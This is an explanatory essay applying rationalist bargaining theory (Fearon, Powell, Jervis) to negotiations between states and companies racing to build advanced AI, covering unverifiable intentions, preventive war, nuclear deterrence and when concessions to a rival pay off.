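# Negotiating with rivals that are building advanced AI when their intentions cannot be verified

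## What is being negotiated, and why can intentions not be verified?

Governments and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compete with one another, but some may come to want agreements to slow down, leave each other's computer networks alone, keep AI away from nuclear weapons, or share the income from AI. In any such agreement, each side has to decide how much to give up without knowing what the other side will want in the long run. Political scientists have studied this problem in international politics for decades, mostly as it applies to territory and weapons, and a smaller, recent literature applies their work to AI.

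Suppose an American company trains a system that finds flaws in software better than any human team, a year before any Chinese developer can. The United States could use it to repair the software of its own hospitals and power companies, sell that service abroad, or break into Chinese military networks and use the access to dictate terms. Officials in Beijing can see the data centres being built and read the product announcements, but these would look much the same under all three plans. Officials in Washington have the same problem when they watch a fast-improving Chinese developer.

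*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the American half of this case. It considers a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for a state to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Rivals would most fear its use for "trampling", the paper's term for threatening another country's survival. A government that expects trampling might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

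It is far from clear that AI could provide such a lead, as Patell and Guest themselves say. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will give no state a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe. If they think a rival is close to being able to launch a disarming first strike, they have a motive to attack, even if they are wrong.

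### Capability, compliance and intentions

A negotiator wants to know the rival's capability (what it can do), compliance (whether it is keeping an agreement) and intentions (what it will want later). Some of these are much harder to determine than others.

Outsiders can observe part of a rival's capability. Large data centres need land, electricity and chips, all of which leave traces, though what the software can do is harder to see. Outsiders can also observe part of a rival's compliance, which is what "verification" in arms control means checking. AI complicates this because, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

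Jervis (1988) argued in *War and Misperception* that a state's intentions may be impossible to determine even after the events, with every record open. In his example, two British officials, Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson, wrote opposing memoranda before 1914 on what Germany wanted. Jervis thought historians still could not be sure whether the answer that guided British policy was correct.

One reason intentions cannot be verified is that a state can change its plans, and a spy can steal only the current ones. Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that leaders who sincerely want to preserve the status quo cannot bind their successors, or even themselves. A Chinese official who trusts one American president still has to guess what the next will want. Past conduct is of limited help. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis asked whether a reputation attaches to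 the leader, the regime or the country, and found neither good theory nor solid evidence to settle the question.

Aims can also change with power. Game theorists call an actor's hidden preferences, such as whether its aims are limited or unlimited, its "type", and their standard models hold the type fixed. Patell and Guest think this assumption fails badly for AI. A state that behaves well while others can resist it may behave differently once they cannot, and no official alive has held the kind of power that a decisive strategic advantage would bring. Even decades of restraint are therefore weak evidence of how a state would act once others could no longer resist it.

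Asking a state about its aims does not help its rivals tell whether those aims are limited. A state with limited aims will say so, but one that plans to dominate its rivals gains by saying the same, because the claim keeps them calm while it builds its lead.

A state's actions often show its intentions no more clearly than its words do. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade. The British saw the German fleet as a weapon aimed at them, and Jervis thinks they were right, but they overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany. He calls this the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe.

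According to *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub, 2009), Cold War planners estimated an adversary's intentions from its capabilities, combined with worst-case scenarios. This shortcut is prudent in one respect, but it treats every gain in a rival's capability as evidence of hostility, and nearly every AI developer is gaining capability all the time.

Scholars disagree about how far this pessimism should go. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (winter 2014/15), Sebastian Rosato argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions, and that competition will therefore remain the norm. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied in the same journal in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). The answer depends partly on how much confidence a negotiator needs. Rosato requires confident conclusions, but a government deciding whether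 to attack can work with less. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary would be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would then trample anyone. Suppose Beijing puts the chance of each at one half, given the one before. The chance of being trampled is then one in eight. If some American measure lowers the last figure from 0.5 to 0.2, even without verifying US intentions, the total falls to one in twenty, which might be enough to make war look like a bad bet.

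### Policies and actors

Several terms for dealing with a rival are easy to confuse, but a hypothetical example shows how they differ. Suppose Beijing demands that Washington lift its limits on the sale of advanced AI chips.

*Accommodation* is the broad term for a state adjusting its policy or giving something up to reduce conflict. Washington might agree to consult Beijing before it tightens the limits further. *Appeasement* is accommodation through concessions meant to satisfy the rival's demands, so Washington would lift some or all of the limits. The word has been pejorative since the Munich agreement of 1938, but a policy that fits the description may or may not be wise. *Reassurance* aims to change what the rival believes. Washington could export no chips and still try, by words or acts, to convince Beijing that it does not intend to harm China. Under *arms control*, both sides accept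 limits on what they build or use, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a single AI system. *Deterrence* requires no concession. In Jervis's definition, one actor deters another by convincing it that the expected punishment for an act outweighs the act's value, and the expected punishment depends on how severe and how likely the target thinks the punishment would be.

States mix these policies, and people disagree about where one ends and another begins. Some object that reassuring an adversary is already a concession. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would offer reassurance for its own benefit, because a war with a near-equal would be ruinous even if America won. They cite times in the Cold War when American planners put stability ahead of the ability to win when shaping their nuclear forces.

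It is also less clear who should negotiate over AI than it was with missiles. Companies build the most capable systems (frontier AI), while governments control the armies and sign the treaties. A company can promise its competitors that it will slow down, but it cannot promise what its government will do with the product. Foreign governments may also doubt that the company is independent. When the London laboratory DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power, according to work that Patell and Guest quote. That view has some basis, because the American defence department has since made awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. So a rival that wants to judge an American company's intentions has to judge the American government's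 as well.

### The bargaining range

The usual starting point for explaining why rivals with opposed interests could reach an agreement is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). Fearon argues that because fighting causes losses on both sides, both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the spoils the war produces. A good explanation of war therefore has to show what stopped them from agreeing.

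His model has two states, A and B, and a prize worth 1 that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes everything. If A wins with probability 0.6 and fighting does damage worth 0.1 to each side, A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a fight and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.5. B prefers any deal that gives A less than 0.7, because that leaves B more than 0.3. Both states therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting.

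That interval is the *bargaining range*. It runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and the c's are the two sides' costs, so its width is the sum of the costs. If A is stronger, the range shifts in A's favour but does not close. The costs are measured relative to what is at stake, so a state that cares intensely about the prize has a low c even if it expects heavy losses. Hidden aims enter the model partly through c, because a rival bent on expansion has a lower c than an otherwise identical peaceful one, and outsiders cannot observe the difference.

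Fearon's argument rests on three assumptions: there is a true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it; neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake; and the prize is divisible. The third seems doubtful for AI if the leader takes all. But Fearon's answer to older disputes over prizes that are hard to divide, such as a throne, seems to apply in part. States can add side payments or link the dispute to other issues, and they could share the income from an AI system even if they could not share the lead.

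Bargaining can still fail, mainly for two reasons. The first is *private information*, together with the incentive to misrepresent it. If the numbers above stay the same but B believes its own chance of winning is 0.7, B insists on at least 0.6 and A on at least 0.5. These add up to 1.1, so no division of 1 can satisfy both. Something like this happened in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. The Japanese knew more about their own army's training, and about Russian weaknesses, than the Russians knew about Japan. They could not resolve the disagreement by talking, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast and any proof would have revealed the war plan.

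Uncertainty about the other side's costs can also lead to war, even when the two sides agree on who would win. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B's cost of fighting is 0.3 and a 40 percent chance that it is 0.1. A can avoid war by demanding 0.7, which either kind of B would accept, or it can demand 0.9, which only the high-cost B would accept. If A's payoff from war is 0.5, the higher demand is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 to A on average. That is more than 0.7, so a rational A runs a 40 percent risk of war.

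A could ask B which kind it is. But if A demands less from a B that claims to be tough, every B will claim to be tough, and A will learn nothing from the answer. Fearon proves a version of this result: when B loses nothing by making an announcement, A makes the same demand whatever B says. A state can also have reason to seem milder than it is. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation, because revealing the truth about his support for Austria would have made Germany look like the aggressor. AI rivals have both incentives, so they may exaggerate their progress to get better terms and play down their ambitions to avoid alarm. The standard but imperfect solution is to use costly signals, which are acts that an actor with other intentions would lose too much by taking.

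Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, shows in a model that even "cheap talk" can affect what states believe about each other's intentions. A threatened state in the model can arm, realign its alliances or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. A threat may therefore harm the state that makes it, which gives others a reason to take it seriously. Professions of goodwill do not carry the same risk, so they would seem to gain less credibility from this.

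The second reason is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because both sides know that one of them will have reason to break it later. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Suppose in the model that A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if it strikes second. A then needs a share of at least 0.65 to leave B alone, but B will leave A alone only if A's share is at most 0.55, so no peaceful division holds. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out every peaceful deal, and he finds no leaders who reasoned this way even in 1914. More often, he argues, such an advantage narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and makes other problems worse. A shift in power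 over time can have a similar effect, because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to demand more once it is stronger.

The gunslingers already understand each other's wishes perfectly, so being able to read minds would make them no safer. For the same reason, verifying AI rivals' intentions would help only where the obstacle to a deal is private information. Where the obstacle is commitment, a deal needs something that changes what the parties will later be able to do, or what they would gain by cheating.

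### Two readings of one hostile act

Governments have to respond to what they see. If a rival moves its largest AI data centre inside a mountain and stops publishing research, it may fear an attack, or it may be preparing a *breakout*, a secret or sudden advance that breaks an agreement and aims at a lead nobody can counter.

Jervis set out the two readings in a 1976 book, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching memo, compares them. In the *spiral model*, conflict grows out of punishment. One state punishes another, believing this will improve its behaviour, but the other becomes angry or frightened and acts more aggressively. The first concludes that it was too gentle and punishes harder. Two states with minor differences can reach war this way, and the remedy is conciliation. In the *deterrence model*, conflict grows out of concessions. The rival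 takes them as a sign of weakness and demands more, and when the conceding state finally stands firm, the rival dismisses the warning and goes too far. The remedy is to be unyielding from the start. Tighter chip controls would therefore be the wrong response to the data centre in the mountain if the spiral model applies, and looser controls would be wrong if the deterrence model does.

Choosing correctly would require knowing whether the rival is an aggressor. According to the memo, it also matters whether the rival sees itself as one. An aggressor that knows it is one will assume that others know too, and will interpret a concession as a sign of fear. Other aggressors sincerely feel that they are victims (the memo's example is Wilhelmine Germany), and with them concessions may be safer.

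States are bad at judging how they look to others. Jervis found that statesmen generally believe their own intentions are clear, especially when they are peaceful. In 1907–08 President Theodore Roosevelt played up his tensions with Japan so that Britain would restrain the Japanese, but the British decided that Washington needed the warning instead. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) call this sort of failure a "misunderstanding" about what the other side believes. They distinguish it from "mistrust" of the other side's preferences or capabilities and "misperception" of its actions. Inspectors who count chips can reduce misperception and some of the mistrust, but it is harder to see what they could do about a government that takes its own innocence for granted.

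Both mistakes have led to war. In the 1930s, the appeasers misread Hitler completely, and their opponents judged him better but, in Jervis's view, still failed to see that only war would stop him. A mistake matters less to a state that can survive it. Such a state can wait for clearer evidence, while a vulnerable one has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Jervis recounts that when Americans argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country was safe enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. The same disagreement now divides those who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage from those who, like Fearon, expect nuclear deterrence to hold despite AI.

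## Why does a rival's rising capability make agreements hard to keep?

A shift in power can create a commitment problem even between rivals that know each other's aims. A state that expects to be much weaker in a few years may prefer to fight a *preventive war* while it still has a good chance of winning. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, both states would prefer a guarantee against later exploitation to a costly war, but they know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

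### A deal that fails with nothing hidden

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) studied this situation using models in which both sides know everything about each other, so bluffing and secrecy cannot cause the war. A simplified two-period example shows how the argument works.

A declining state and a rising state divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The winner of a war in the first period takes the prize in both periods, while the winner of a war in the second takes only that period's prize. A war in either period lowers each side's payoff by 0.2. The declining state would win a first-period war with probability 0.7, so that war is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 to it and 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4 to the rising state.

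Fighting would give the declining state 1.2 and the rising state 0.4, a total of 1.6, while peace leaves 2 to share. If a court could enforce a deal, the two states could easily sign one. For example, the declining state could take the whole prize in the first period and 0.4 in the second, for a total of 1.4, leaving the rising state 0.6. Each would be 0.2 better off than if they fought.

Without a court to enforce it, the deal breaks down in the second period. If the declining state's chance of winning has by then fallen to 0.2, a war would be worth 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 to it. If the rising state makes the offers, it can then offer nothing instead of the promised 0.4, and the declining state will have to accept. Peace can therefore give the declining state at most the whole of the first period's prize, worth 1. Attacking in the first period is worth 1.2, so it attacks, and both states end up worse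 off than under the deal.

If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to q in the second period, a war then is worth q − 0.2 to it (if q is at least 0.2), and the rising state will offer only that much. Peace over both periods is then worth at most 1 + q − 0.2 to the declining state. This matches the 1.2 it expects from fighting now only if q is at least 0.4, so peace is possible if its chance falls to 0.5 but not if it falls to 0.3.

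A small increase in the cost of war would not help here. The declining state bears the same cost whether it fights now or later, so the cost does not affect its choice between the two, and the threshold stays at 0.4. But once war costs 0.4 or more, attacking today is worth at most 1, and the declining state has no reason to attack, however far it expects to decline.

The result also depends on who sets the terms later. If the declining state could still make the offers in the second period, it would offer the rising state the 0.6 that state could get by fighting and keep 0.4 for itself. Peace would then be worth 1.4 to the declining state, and there would be no war. So an arrangement that gave the weaker party a real say over later terms might keep the peace even if it didn't change the balance of power, but the stronger party would have to keep respecting it.

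### How large a shift is too large?

In Powell's version of preventive war, war can break out even though the declining state makes every offer, because the game goes on indefinitely and the stakes over a long future outweigh anything the rising state can hand over today. Let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, and d the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. If both states are patient enough, they fight whenever Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause it. If war destroys half the prize or more, no shift is large enough, because Δ cannot exceed 1.

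In general, bargaining fails when power shifts by more from one period to the next than the two sides together would save by not fighting. A slower shift is less dangerous because the rising state stays weak for longer, and while it is weak it has the motive and the means to keep making concessions.

The commitment model predicts that agreements are harder to keep when the parties expect a long future together. Most theories of cooperation predict the opposite, because people who expect to meet again have a reason to behave. Dustin Tingley tested the commitment model's prediction in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011). Participants in his laboratory experiments played for money, dividing a resource while their bargaining strength changed, and Tingley varied how likely they were to go on playing. They wasted more of the resource when further rounds were more likely, as the model predicts.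 This is good evidence that people can follow the model's logic in a simple setting, but little evidence of how often governments would act on it with cities at stake.

Powell shows that the same rule covers several cases that Fearon had treated separately. When striking first is an advantage, a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to do so, which amounts to a shift in power. Prizes that cannot be divided also create a commitment problem. If only one state could lead in AI, both would do better to draw lots, with the same odds as in a war, than to fight. They cannot settle it this way because the loser would refuse to accept the result.

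Concessions can also shift power when the thing conceded is a source of strength, as in Powell's examples of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Fearon showed in a 1996 model that if small concessions of this kind move the balance only slightly, the states never fight, even though each concession leads to further demands. The stronger state takes a little more each round and always stops just short of the point where the other would rather go to war. War comes when a concession produces a jump in the balance, as the loss of a mountain pass might. In Powell's variant the jump has to be fairly large, at least 25 points if war destroys a fifth of the prize. Advanced AI chips are also a source of strength, so conceding them can shift power, but nobody knows whether some quantity of them would produce a jump.

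Powell accepts that misjudgement between states matters, but he thinks it cannot fully explain why they fight. In the standard models of bargaining under uncertainty, a state that knew exactly what its rival wanted would always concede enough to avoid war, however much that took. Yet in 1939 Britain became readier to fight because Hitler's occupation of the rest of Czechoslovakia had made it more confident about what he wanted. Misjudgement also seems a poor explanation for long civil wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten, by which time the fighters should have known each other's strength quite well. For AI rivals, this means that a perfect test of intentions could make war come sooner.

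Powell also describes a route to war that needs no shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may decide that one war would be cheaper. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the United States had to stay ready for instant retaliation indefinitely, the cost might drive it to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". He seems to have believed that deterrence would work, and he never launched such a war. An open-ended AI race would also be expensive, and a government that saw no end to it might reason the same way.

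### What does AI change?

The most obvious difference is speed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They also gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but Rendall and colleagues note that estimates have quickly moved earlier and many researchers now expect such systems within a decade.

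Whether a shift in power counts as fast depends on how quickly the parties can revise their agreement. A "period" in the models is roughly the time for which the terms stay fixed. If negotiators need two years to rewrite a treaty and the balance changes in six months, they face all at once a shift that they could have handled in small steps. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage notes that past arms control agreements took years to negotiate, and that the competitive positions of AI companies already change within weeks or months.

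AI can also speed up its own development. Programs that write software already do part of the engineering work on new AI systems. If better systems then produce still better ones, and also help to design and manufacture the chips they run on, the result might be what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Today's gap between two rivals would then be a poor guide to next year's. A state would also have less time to react to a rival's breakout, a period known as the response window. A state that feared falling behind would have a reason to act before the process started, when the evidence for it would be weakest.

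There are serious doubts about whether progress would run away like this. Fearon argues that even a brilliant idea for a weapon has to pass through factories, budgets and thousands of small decisions before it becomes a military capability. Rendall and colleagues cite others who expect spies to steal any advance before the leader can exploit it. Production delays and spying would both slow the shift in power, but spying would do so only if the laggard was confident that its spies would succeed.

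In the two-period example, the declining state knew how much stronger its rival would become. With AI, it would have to guess. Suppose it thinks the rival's research is equally likely to succeed, which would cut the declining state's chance of winning to 0.2, or to disappoint, which would cut it only to 0.6. Peace is then worth at most 1 plus half of 0.4, or 1.2, the same as an attack. If the state thinks success is even slightly more likely than disappointment, it attacks, although the breakthrough might never have come.

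Secrecy makes this worse. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, whose work is discussed in Political Violence at a Glance, observe that power shifts large and quick enough to cause a war usually come from deliberate military programmes. They argue that if rivals can see such a programme, the threat of a preventive attack should deter a state from starting it, and peace should hold. If rivals cannot see it, the state may hope to finish in secret and present them with the result. Rivals know this and may attack on ambiguous evidence. Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

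In the two-period example, the declining state might attack on little evidence. If the rival is not secretly building anything, the state's chance of winning stays at 0.7 and peace is worth up to 1.5. If the rival is building, peace is worth at most 1. An attack is worth 1.2 either way. The state will therefore attack once it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above 60 percent, which means that close to four in ten such attacks could hit a rival that was doing nothing. If its chance of winning today were 0.8 instead of 0.7, it would attack once it thought the chance of a secret programme was above one in three. Debs and Monteiro also find in their own model that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to fall on states that are not arming.

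AI falls between their two cases. Large data centres are easy to see, but Brundage points out that someone can know where the chips are without knowing who controls them or what they are computing. Improvements in algorithms, which let a developer get more from the same chips, are even harder to observe. A rival could therefore track the size of a programme fairly well and still be unsure how much power it would bring.

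AI could also ease the problem. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced systems might help states monitor agreements, or even make commitments they could not later break. Such commitments would remove the cause of preventive war in Powell's models. But the systems would have to exist, and rivals would have to trust them, before the dangerous shift in power.

### Could an AI lead overcome nuclear weapons?

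All of this assumes that a lead in AI would give a state a much better chance of imposing its will. Fearon, whose earlier work did much to establish the theory, does not think it would do so between nuclear powers. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he points out that before 1945 a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a nuclear state can destroy them without winning a battle. That is why North Korea, with 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's, is fairly safe from invasion by either. Their much larger economies do not change this, and Fearon infers that an AI-driven economic boom would not either.

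To escape this situation, a state would need either to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or to stop all of them from arriving. The strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. The defender could meanwhile add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and move its launchers at random. Better intelligence would not help much in predicting random movements. Even if a state had a perfect missile shield, a rival could send weapons by undersea drone or smuggle them into the country in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

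Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. In the auction, how much a state cares about the issue matters at least as much as its strength. In the two-period example, the declining state's later prospects therefore don't fall very far on matters it regards as vital. Nuclear weapons also make a preventive war far more destructive. Powell's formula already implies that a war that destroys half of what is at stake is not worth starting, and a nuclear war would presumably destroy more.

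Deterrence offers weaker protection on lesser matters. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the opening phase of an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that states may respond to a threat to their deterrent with a costly and dangerous arms build-up. He makes an exception for AI that could control minds on a large scale, and sees no defence against it.

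Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon moves too easily from "hard to imagine" to "unlikely". Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be possible. They compare people speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That seems a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do. Fearon gives specific reasons why a disarming strike would be hard, and several of them, such as random choices and the lack of any realistic test, would apply even to an intelligent attacker. On present evidence, his argument is the stronger one for the next few years. It is less secure for systems far beyond today's, where both sides are guessing.

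Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that they act on what they believe, which matters especially here because nobody can show in advance that a deterrent would survive an AI-assisted strike. Fearon thinks a calculated first strike is unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to shoot. Such a crisis could arise if just a few officials on one side believed that the rival's AI had found their submarines.

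### Is a faster race safer?

Sarah Kreps argues that a quicker and more open AI race could be safer than a slower one, even though slowing down might seem the natural way to prevent a large and rapid shift in power. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before advanced AI arrives, when nobody knows how far rivals have got or what they would do if they succeeded. A quicker and more open race would shorten that period. She compares it to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once advanced AI exists, governments could use it to simulate crises and see how an adversary would probably interpret their moves.

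Brundage, in the next chapter, sees speed as the danger. Companies under pressure cut corners on testing and security, and he notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Between states, he fears that automated systems could escalate a war before anyone can step in, and that a government could attack because it thinks it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent. The Cold War rivals had decades to develop doctrines and hotlines, and he expects AI to leave far less time.

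Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they make different assumptions about the future. Kreps assumes that general AI is 15 to 30 years away and that rivals can observe each other's progress reasonably well. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Someone who expects thirty years of uncertainty will worry less about a burst of rapid AI development than someone who thinks the race may be over in two years.

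Kreps's remedy also addresses only part of the problem. Openness reduces misjudgement, but a state that correctly sees it is about to fall far behind could still start a preventive war. Debs and Monteiro's work supports her case for openness, because threats can deter a programme that everyone can see, but it does not support her case for speed. On this reasoning, a slow, visible race would be safest, and the fast, visible race that Kreps recommends would be safer than a fast, secret one. Kreps acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival does not may put itself at a disadvantage.

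### Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI?

Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the research organisation RAND doubt that AI will cause a major war. They explain why in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a July 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Mueller co-wrote. A separate working paper by Burdette and Hiwot Demelash focuses on preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues cite it when they argue that it is hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

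They give other reasons for doubt. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail, since it is unclear whether cyberattacks could cripple a national AI programme. Mueller adds that the state that is behind may not want to stop the leader. China could let American companies do the expensive early research, copy the results, and try to put them to use faster. A government with that plan would want spies inside the American laboratories and would have little interest in bombing them.

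Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a shift in the balance of power. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan increases the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the United States and China might fight over it anyway.

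An attack on AI projects also need not be a war in the usual sense. Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as missile strikes, and some of these would take few resources and be hard to trace. Nuclear weapons are therefore less reassuring, because nuclear retaliation is a believable response to an invasion but much less so to a mysterious fire at a power station. That also makes threats to sabotage a rival's projects plausible, though a sabotage campaign could still escalate.

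In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should race harder, because a comfortable lead would let it use some of its time advantage for safety work and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The argument has some force, since a developer with no lead has little room to slow down. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan works only if China does nothing while the lead grows, and then either gives in or can be defeated with acceptable losses. Fearon's argument strengthens this objection. If nuclear weapons protect China from an American lead, the lead will not force Beijing to accept a safety regime. If they do not, Beijing has a strong reason to act before the lead becomes decisive. The United States might still use a lead to win concessions in exchange for a share of the benefits, but only if China believes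 it will keep sharing them.

How far the race has gone is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign in China's public behaviour that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that Washington has loosened its limits on chip exports, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions, and they fear that American talk of a race could start one. But public behaviour is weak evidence of a state's secret plans.

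Rendall and colleagues add a danger that is absent from Powell's models, where one state or the other always ends up with the prize. The winner of a race might build a system that it cannot control, in which case both states lose. This gives rivals a common interest that they would not have in an ordinary contest over territory, and a reason to share safety research even while they compete. But Rendall and colleagues also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials who fear a rival might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. Officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to attack a rival over it, Rendall and colleagues observe, but they are also less likely to take precautions with their own.

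## When does it pay to make concessions to a rival whose aims are unknown?

*Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell, 1996) studies a declining state that is unsure what its rival wants, whereas Powell's models of preventive war, published ten years later, assume that each state knows exactly what the other wants.

The model is a simplified version of Britain's position in the 1930s. A rising state makes demands, and the declining state does not know whether they will ever stop. If the rising state's aims are limited, the declining state would rather meet them than go to war. If they are unlimited, it would rather fight, and fight soon, because it is getting weaker. Waiting lets it learn more about the rival but leaves it in a weaker position if war comes, while standing firm early raises the risk of fighting a rival that it could have satisfied. Powell finds that the declining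 state will generally try a series of concessions.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, describes a 1995 paper in which Powell treated appeasement as a problem of timing. One state chooses when to stop conceding and fight, and the other chooses when to stop making demands. The states do not negotiate the size of each concession. Fearon notes that this game has several equilibria (stable combinations of strategies) even when neither side is uncertain about the other, so a government cannot determine exactly when to stop from the theory alone.

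### A threshold for conceding

A made-up example shows how confident a government needs to be before it concedes. Suppose that standing firm leads to a conflict in which the government loses 60 units, whatever the rival's aims are. If it concedes, it loses 20. A rival with limited aims is then satisfied, but a rival with unlimited aims takes the concession and fights later, and the government loses another 100. If L is the probability that the rival's aims are limited, a government that concedes loses 20 + 100(1 − L) on average. This is less than 60 if L is above 0.6, so the government should concede if it thinks the rival's aims are more than 60% likely to be limited.

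The example assumes that a refusal always leads to conflict and that a later conflict is worse than an immediate one. The threshold changes a lot if either assumption changes.

| Assumption | Average cost of standing firm | Average cost of conceding | Conceding is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 20 + 100(1 − L) | L is above 0.6 |
| A limited rival would back down half the time | 60 − 30L | 20 + 100(1 − L) | L is above 0.86 |
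| A limited rival would back down two times in three | 60 − 40L | 20 + 100(1 − L) | never |
| Delay strengthens the conceding side, so a later conflict costs 70 | 60 | 20 + 70(1 − L) | L is above 0.43 |
| Delay strengthens it further, so a later conflict costs 40 | 60 | 20 + 40(1 − L) | L is above 0 |

A government can be nearly certain that its rival has limited aims and still be right to refuse a concession, because a rival that wants little may not think the concession is worth fighting for. The government also has to estimate how such a rival would react to a refusal.

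If AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, the loss from a later conflict with a rival whose aims are unlimited might be far greater than 100. If it were 1,000, the government would have to be more than 96 percent sure that the rival's aims were limited before it conceded. But a conflict today between nuclear powers could also be ruinous, and if the loss from standing firm were 600 rather than 60, the threshold would drop to 42 percent. Someone who fears only the future loss will therefore nearly always recommend firmness, while fear of only a present war will nearly always lead them to recommend concessions.

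### Satisfying the rival, learning about it, and buying time

Governments concede for different reasons, and a concession that fails for one purpose may succeed for another.

The most familiar reason to make concessions is to satisfy the rival. This works if the rival's demands are limited or if the concessions change what it wants. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, mentions a model by the economist Jack Hirshleifer in which a state becomes less inclined to aggression as it receives concessions, so they can work even on a state that starts out aggressive.

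A government may also concede to learn what its rival wants. Suppose it splits the concession in the example into two parts and loses 10 by making each one, while each round of delay adds 20 to the losses from war. Those losses are 60 at the start, 80 after one part and 100 after both. The government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that one part will satisfy the rival, a 30 percent chance that the rival wants both parts and nothing more, and a 30 percent chance that its aims are unlimited.

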